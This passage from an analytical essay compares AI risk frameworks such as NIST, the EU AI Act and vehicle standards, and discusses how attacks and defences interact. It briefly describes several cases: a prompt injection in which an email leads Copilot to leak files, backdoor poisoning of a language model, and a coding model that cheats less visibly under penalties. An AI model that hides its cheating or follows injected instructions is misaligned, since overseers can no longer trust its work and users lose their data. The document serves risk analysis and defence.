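The repository covers most of the seven, but not always separately. It has headings for attacks on AI systems, for malicious use and for AI that pursues the wrong goals. It puts fragility and much of poor development together under "lack of capability or robustness". It includes theft under security and spreads illegality over several domains, depending on whom the breach harms.

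*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) goes further by connecting causes to effects. First-order risks come from choices about the system, such as its data, design and intended use. They lead to second-order risks, such as discrimination, once the system is in use. For example, small errors in essay-scoring software do little harm when it gives feedback on ungraded homework, but in a national exam they could keep a student out of university.

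Linking second-order risks to the first-order risks that cause them can save work, because a team can ignore a second-order risk if its system does not have the first-order risk that leads to it. This works only if the team knows all the ways a harm can arise. Developers who removed gender from a hiring model's inputs might wrongly decide that it could not discriminate by gender. The model could still do so through other inputs, as Amazon's recruiting tool did when it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

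Tan and colleagues also found that older software frameworks mostly consider harm to the organisation that builds the software. In one list of 12 risks, only safety concerned the effects on users, society or the environment. In another list of 64, only two risks did. The new bank guidance has much the same emphasis, since it focuses on financial consequences.

NIST's 2023 framework instead lists the qualities of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy protection, and fairness. Hacking and theft come under security. Fragility is mainly a lack of reliability or resilience. Incorrect learning has no heading of its own, but a system that learned the wrong goal would not be valid for its purpose.

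A buyer can use a list of qualities to ask a supplier for evidence of each one. The list is less useful for finding the cause of a problem, because poor development can damage any of the qualities. NIST deals with causes through four activities: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). Understanding the relevant laws is the first item under "govern", so NIST treats legal compliance as a management task, not as a property of the system.

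In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks. Some, such as information security and intellectual property, overlap with Gibian's categories, but others, such as the environmental impact of training and running models, do not.

### European law and road vehicles

A binding framework needs clearer boundaries, because someone must decide who does the work. The European Union's AI Act divides much of that work between two articles, which apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

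Article 9 requires the company that provides such a system to manage its risks throughout its life. The company has to consider threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It deals with errors and changing conditions separately from attacks, which include data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

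Articles 9 and 15 cover hacking, fragility and much of misuse. They cover poor development and incorrect learning less directly, through requirements for testing and accuracy. They offer little to a developer whose model a competitor has copied, because Article 9 is meant to protect the public, and Article 15 mentions attacks on confidentiality but does not address theft separately.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028.

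Cars are largely outside the two articles because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws. Their engineers already divide the problem more finely, using four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one of them written jointly with the engineering association SAE:

| Document | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A brake controller stops working |
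| ISO 21448 | Performance limits and foreseeable misuse, with nothing broken | A camera cannot see well in fog, or a driver stops watching the road |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyberattacks | Someone takes control of the steering over a network |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The data used to train a pedestrian detector contain too few children |

A Waymo car that waited at a dark traffic signal had no broken part, so ISO 21448 would cover its hesitation. Engineers following that standard search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, as well as dealing with the known ones. It is the closest match to fragility among these frameworks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned systems, because a flaw in the training data is neither a broken part nor an ordinary programming error.

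Separate documents let each group of specialists use suitable methods. Engineers can test a thousand brake controllers to estimate how often one fails, but they cannot use such tests to estimate how often someone will attack the steering. But some problems cross the boundaries. Putting stickers on a stop sign to confuse a car's camera is an attack, even though the attacker never touches the car's electronics, and a faded sign might confuse the camera in the same way. A security measure can also create a safety problem, for example if checking that a message is genuine delays an order to brake. Companies therefore need people who work across the standards.

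The four documents also concentrate on the vehicle, so checking each car separately would not have revealed Waymo's shortage of remote staff.

### Coverage of the seven categories

In the table below, "yes" means a framework addresses the category explicitly. "Partly" means it covers only some of the category or merges it with something broader. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might change a few.

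| Framework | Hackability | Fragility | Poor development | Incorrect learning | Misuse | Theft | Illegality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibian's three-part process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
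| Google DeepMind's four areas | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| NIST's framework | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Four vehicle standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Fragility gets the best coverage, since every framework addresses it at least partly and most do so explicitly. Illegality gets the least coverage in the technical frameworks, probably because engineers leave it to lawyers. An organisation that adopted only the bank guidance would also need to address hacking and theft. One that used only the 2019 list would need legal advice and better checks on how it builds its models.

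A framework that covers more risks is not necessarily better. Gibian's process scores well on coverage partly because its three headings are so broad that almost anything fits under them. The vehicle standards omit illegality, but they give engineers far more detailed instructions for handling the problems they cover.

### What the seven categories leave out

The seven categories describe one system at a time, so they can miss harms that come from many systems together. Suppose each of five banks wrongly declines 10 percent of good applicants. If the banks use different models that make independent errors, a good applicant's chance of being declined by all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five buy the same model and use the same cut-off, the chance is one in ten. Real banks would fall between these two extremes.

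Each bank's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so its own tests would not reveal the difference. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider whether their models share data or assumptions, but this applies to the models within one bank. A bank may not know which model its competitors have bought, so only a regulator or the supplier is likely to see that an applicant has, in effect, been judged once instead of five times.

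Competition can cause a similar problem. Suppose two developers each want to test a model for two more months, but either would lose customers by waiting alone, so both release early. Each release might qualify as poor development, but telling one company to test for longer would not remove the pressure on it, while a rule that applied to both might. DeepMind would call this a structural risk, and the MIT repository has a heading for competitive dynamics.

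The list also omits systems that work as intended and break no law but still leave people worse off. If a company replaced 30 recruiters with a hiring tool that was accurate, secure and fair to every applicant, the recruiters would lose their jobs, but none of the seven labels would apply. Gibian's process goes beyond his list by including the question "Who does this AI replace?" in its ethical review. He also considers ethical concerns a valid reason to abandon a fully legal project.

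## Whether the seven risks can be measured and managed together

An organisation with a limited budget may have to choose between retraining a loan model that has drifted and stopping brokers who try to fool it. The choice would be easier if its managers could measure all seven risks in the same units. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each harmful event by its cost and add up the results:

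R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

where p is the chance that an event happens within a year and c is the loss if it does. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each year of a power cut that costs $2 million, and a 2 percent chance of a flood that costs $5 million. Its risk is 0.10 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = $0.3 million a year. A generator that halves the loss from a power cut is therefore worth up to $100,000 a year.

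This works if someone can estimate the probabilities, and if the probabilities stay the same whatever the company does to protect itself. For example, buying a generator doesn't change how often power cuts happen.

### Why the formula fails against an attacker

Suppose a filter for malicious files makes a mistake on one input in 10,000. A million ordinary inputs then produce about 100 errors. If each error costs $50 to clean up, the total loss is $5,000, and halving the error rate halves that loss.

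If an attacker makes 10,000 tries, varied enough that the filter's errors are independent, and the error rate is 1 in 10,000, his chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. He can then send the same file as often as he likes, and the filter will be wrong every time. If the developers halve the error rate, he needs 20,000 tries for the same chance, but he can do just as much damage afterwards. A limit of 100 tries a day might protect the company better, because 10,000 tries would take 100 days. He could get around it by opening more accounts, as the companies copying Claude allegedly did.

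Risk analysts argued about this problem long before it came up in AI. To decide which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists, the Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Cox (2008) objected that the three factors can depend on one another, that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget. Cox also considered the numbers given to the three factors subjective and ambiguous.

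Dependence between factors can greatly change the expected loss. Suppose a company's AI assistant can reach files about a merger on one day in ten. A data theft costs $1 million on those days and $10,000 on the others, so a theft at a random time costs $109,000 on average. But an attacker who follows the business news and waits for the merger will cost the company $1 million, about nine times as much.

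Past records can also mislead a defender who knows less than the attacker. Brown and Cox (2011) give an invented example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

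Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who saw only the totals would strengthen the defences against type A, which would push attackers towards type B, and more attacks would succeed. An AI company could make the same mistake with its log of attempted attacks, which seldom records how skilled each attacker was.

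In another of their examples, an attacker can choose between two targets. An attack on A has a 30 percent chance of success and an attack on B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at each. If the attacker has to choose now, he will choose B, so the defender should protect B. But suppose he can first find out whether an attack on B would work, and will switch to A if it would not. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the protection saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which for an AI system depends partly on how many trial inputs an outsider can submit.

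Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but Ezell's point about scale matters to anyone applying an alternative to thousands of targets.

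The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was milder. It called treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence "philosophically suitable", but warned that the tools have pitfalls, which are sometimes minor and sometimes invalidate the results. This seems fair, because the three factors are a useful list of things to find out about an attack, even when multiplying them gives a bad estimate of the risk.

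### Modelling the attacker's choice

In Cox's two-level alternative, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss after that response. This is a simple form of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In *Game Theory and Risk Analysis*, Cox (2009) argues that game theory and risk analysis need each other, because someone still has to estimate the probable results of each pair of attacker and defender choices.

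Standard game theory usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua call this unrealistic for terrorism, since opponents try to hide their aims and beliefs. In their method, the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, works out what each possible attacker would do, and uses this to calculate the probability of each attack.

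Suppose a bank thinks a dishonest broker could gain anything from nothing to $20,000 by fooling its loan model, with every amount equally likely. Finding a trick takes about 10,000 trial applications. If each costs the broker $1, the search costs $10,000, and there is a 50 percent chance he will think it worthwhile. If the bank raises the cost to $1.50 per application, perhaps by requiring an extra document, the chance falls to 25 percent. This halves the probability of an attack, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. These numbers depend on guesses about the broker, but the bank can change the guesses and see whether its decision changes.

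Deterred attackers may go elsewhere, as Zhipu's staff partly did when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled their copying, so one company's defence can increase another's risk.

A defence against incorrect learning can change what a model learns, even without an adversary. For example, penalties for cheating can teach a coding model to cheat less visibly. The formula works best for poor development and fragility, where nothing adapts to the defence. Even for these risks, the probabilities can be hard to estimate. Before December 2025, Waymo had no record of how a blackout across much of San Francisco would affect a fleet of hundreds of cars.

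### Legal duties and other people's losses

Legal duties limit an employer's options, so it should discard the unlawful ones before comparing the costs of the rest. Suppose its hiring tool saves $500,000 a year, but its lawyers conclude that the tool breaks discrimination law. They put the chance of a lawsuit at 10 percent and its cost at $2 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. The formula would favor keeping the tool because the savings exceed that loss, but the law doesn't allow employers to discriminate just because they are willing to pay the damages.

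Some companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Probabilities also have a legitimate use when the law is unsettled, as in Workday's case. A company that does not know how a court would rule has to estimate the chances and decide how much to spend on legal advice and testing, which is different from budgeting for the penalty on a tool it knows is unlawful.

The formula also gives a misleading answer when an organisation counts only its own losses. Suppose a fault in a robotaxi fleet costs the company $200,000 a year in lost fares and costs everyone else $3 million a year in delays. A repair would cost $1 million a year. The company would save money by leaving the fault alone, even though the repair would prevent $3.2 million a year in total losses. A bank that relied on the US guidance's financial definition of model risk could make the same mistake.

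Brown and Cox describe a related problem with an American law that protects infrastructure owners from losses after a terrorist attack. Owners who will not bear the loss have less reason to prevent it, which could leave terrorists with more attractive targets. Fines and lawsuits can correct this by making companies pay for harm to others. A company can also include other people's losses in its calculations, but then it has to put a price on a missed infection or a delayed ambulance. Many hospitals would prefer to set a maximum number of missed cases and find the cheapest way to stay within it.

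### When one defence increases another risk

Even with good measurements of each risk, managers can't manage the seven separately, because a defence against one can change another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed these side effects and suggest that most arise because a defence changes how much a model overfits (does better on its training data than on new data) or memorises individual training records.

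Adversarial training is a good example. Developers deliberately alter inputs and train the model to get them right, which makes it harder to fool. But the model can also memorise more about its training records and behave more distinctively on them. An outsider can then more easily work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. With the bank's loan model, this could reveal who had borrowed from the bank.

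The survey also cites evidence that adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. Duddu and colleagues suspect this is because the trained model gives the same answer over a wider range of similar inputs, so someone copying it needs fewer queries.

In *Amulet*, a paper on a software library for measuring such side effects, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to steal. They applied increasing amounts of it to models for four data sets, copied each model, and checked how often the copy agreed with the original. As the training increased, agreement on census records rose from about 95 to 98 percent. On photographs of faces, it rose from 88 percent to nearly 100 percent, but the agreed answers were correct less often (66 percent, down from 84) because the original had become less accurate. Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial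 training may make theft easier, but they want further tests with stronger defences and newer models.

Side effects can also be helpful. The same researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by poisoning some of its 67,349 training examples, then tried a privacy method that limits the influence of any single example. The method cut the attack's success rate from 98.9 to 2.0 percent with 67 poisoned examples, but with 3,367 the attack still succeeded 98.6 percent of the time. A team that tested only one of these amounts would have misjudged how well the method protects against poisoning.

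Such effects seem to be common in language models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models with defences against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks. They checked 166 times how a defence affected a risk it was not meant to address. About 77 percent of these checks showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse, and some risks more than doubled. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5 percent threshold, compared with the 128 found. Direct questions could miss the damage, which appeared in stronger tests, such as attacks designed to extract training data.

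Defences can interfere with each other too. One way to detect theft is to watermark a model by training it on odd examples, to which only that model and its copies will give a particular answer. A watermark often works like a backdoor. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) explains that adversarial training can suppress the watermark. If one team adds a watermark and another later uses adversarial training to help the model resist attacks, the second team may remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

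These researchers propose checking whether a later defence blocks something an earlier one relies on, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. On 30 new combinations, the check had a balanced accuracy of 86 percent, where guessing would score 50. A simpler rule, which assumes two defences are compatible if developers apply them at different stages, scored 36 percent.

If seven teams each built a defence against one risk, each defence could affect the other six risks, making 7 × 6 = 42 possible side effects. If each team measured only its own risk, nobody would be looking for these side effects. The teams can still run separate tests, but someone has to make sure they all repeat their tests after any team changes the model.

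### One description for accidents and attacks

The best case for managing the seven risks together comes from an older part of computer science. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, describes accidents and attacks in the same terms. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Malice is one of several attributes of a fault, along with whether the fault arose during development or use and whether it came from inside or outside the system.

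| Case | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (hackability) | A malicious email, and a model that cannot reliably separate instructions from data | The model treats the email as an instruction | Private files leave the company |
| Waymo (fragility) | A power cut, and too few remote staff to handle one on that scale | Requests for help pile up | Cars block the streets |
| Epic (poor development) | Treatment orders among the model's inputs | Low scores for patients whom doctors do not yet suspect of having sepsis | No alarm |
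| CoinRun (incorrect learning) | A coin that is always at the right-hand end in training | The agent has learned to go right | The agent runs past the coin |
| Espionage with Claude (misuse) | Users with a harmful purpose | Mostly none | Only if correct service includes refusing spies |
| Copying of Claude (theft) | False accounts | None | Only if correct service includes preventing copying |
| Pirated books (illegality) | Illegal downloads | None | None |

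The first four cases fit well. In the Copilot and Waymo cases, something outside the system caused trouble because of a weakness inside it. Fixing that weakness can help whether or not anyone is attacking. For example, cutting Copilot off from outside servers while it reads strangers' mail keeps it from sending files to them, whether because of an attack or by mistake.

Misuse, theft by copying and illegality are hard to measure and manage with the other risks, because the system may have no error to find. Someone who copies Claude by collecting its answers receives the service that Anthropic sells, and the pirated books caused no fault in Claude's behaviour. Stealing a file of parameters, however, causes an ordinary failure of confidentiality.

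One could make these cases fit by widening the definition of correct service to include refusing to help spies, preventing copying and obeying every law. The 2004 paper allows for this, since it recognises that a specification may be inadequate. But if every unwelcome outcome counts as a failure, the scheme is little help in finding the cause.

### Borrowed terms without the methods

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argued that AI developers had borrowed terms from safety and security engineering without the methods behind them. In cybersecurity, for example, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which tests the model but not the organisation's response. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance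 of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warned that borrowing terms this way can give people a false sense of safety.

The methods can also be unsuitable for software. Hardware engineers may use records of random breakdowns to estimate how often a part will fail. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur under the same conditions, so counting random breakdowns will not reveal them. Khlaaf adds that learned systems pose a further difficulty because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

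Khlaaf also distinguishes between a system being safe and it doing what its developer intended. To a safety engineer, a system that meets its specification may still be dangerous, because the intended behaviour can harm people. An organisation that only checks whether a model follows its instructions has not assessed the model's safety.

Even basic terms are defined inconsistently. Khlaaf follows an international standard in which a person's error produces a fault in the software, which can then produce a failure. Avizienis and colleagues put the fault before the error. Two teams could therefore fill in the same incident form but mean different things by "error" and "fault".

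Khlaaf objects to combining the risks carelessly, but says that a broad safety assessment can include security threats as one kind of hazard. The paper proposes that developers first define the conditions a system should work in, including its users, data and purpose, and then assess the risks of each use separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify each aircraft design. Separate assessments would help with off-label use, because the personnel department would need a new one before using the bank's loan model.

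However, Khlaaf's index rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, so when the hazard is an intelligent attacker, the index has the problems that Cox described. Organisations can include attacks and accidents in the same assessment, but they should rate them differently.

### One owner, separate tests

A sensible compromise would be to administer the seven risks together but measure them separately. An organisation would have one inventory of its AI systems, one channel for reporting incidents and one person accountable for all seven risks, but each risk would have its own tests and thresholds.

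The inventory would record where each system's data came from, who may use the system and which defences it has. A lawyer could use the inventory to trace pirated books, and a security team could use it to find a watermark before retraining a model. The shared reporting channel helps because the person who notices a problem often does not know its cause. A loan officer who sees a run of odd approvals can't tell whether a broker has fooled the model or the economy has changed, and should not have to choose a department before reporting them.

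Managing the risks together has drawbacks. An urgent report of a break-in could get lost among routine complaints, so someone has to sort reports quickly, and lawyers may need to keep some of them confidential. An accountable owner is unlikely to understand both sepsis labels and prompt injection, and should not be able to overrule specialists just to meet a launch date. The owner should settle disputes that no single team can, such as whether to accept a less accurate model because it is harder to fool.

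For the bank's loan model, the thresholds might look like this:

| Category | Possible condition for release |
|---|---|
| Hackability | Hired testers cannot find a repeatable trick in 10,000 tries |
| Fragility | In a simulated recession, the error rate no more than doubles |
| Poor development | An outside reviewer can reproduce the test results from the original records |
| Incorrect learning | On old loans, the model predicts full repayment, not just the first year's |
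| Misuse | Only loan officers can see the scores |
| Theft | Nobody can make a close copy within the limit on queries |
| Illegality | Lawyers approve the model, and the bank knows of no equally good model that does less harm to protected groups |

These conditions have no common unit, and a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

The bank still has to divide its budget once a model meets all seven conditions. Suppose it can afford either retraining that would prevent $300,000 of ordinary losses a year, or a security measure that would reduce the loss from a successful attack from $5 million to $1 million. The security measure is worth more if the chance of such an attack is above 7.5 percent a year (300,000 / 4,000,000). The bank only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, not estimate it precisely. If the measure would also deter some attackers,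 it could be worth buying at a lower probability. The bank should also ask how else the measure would affect the model before deciding.
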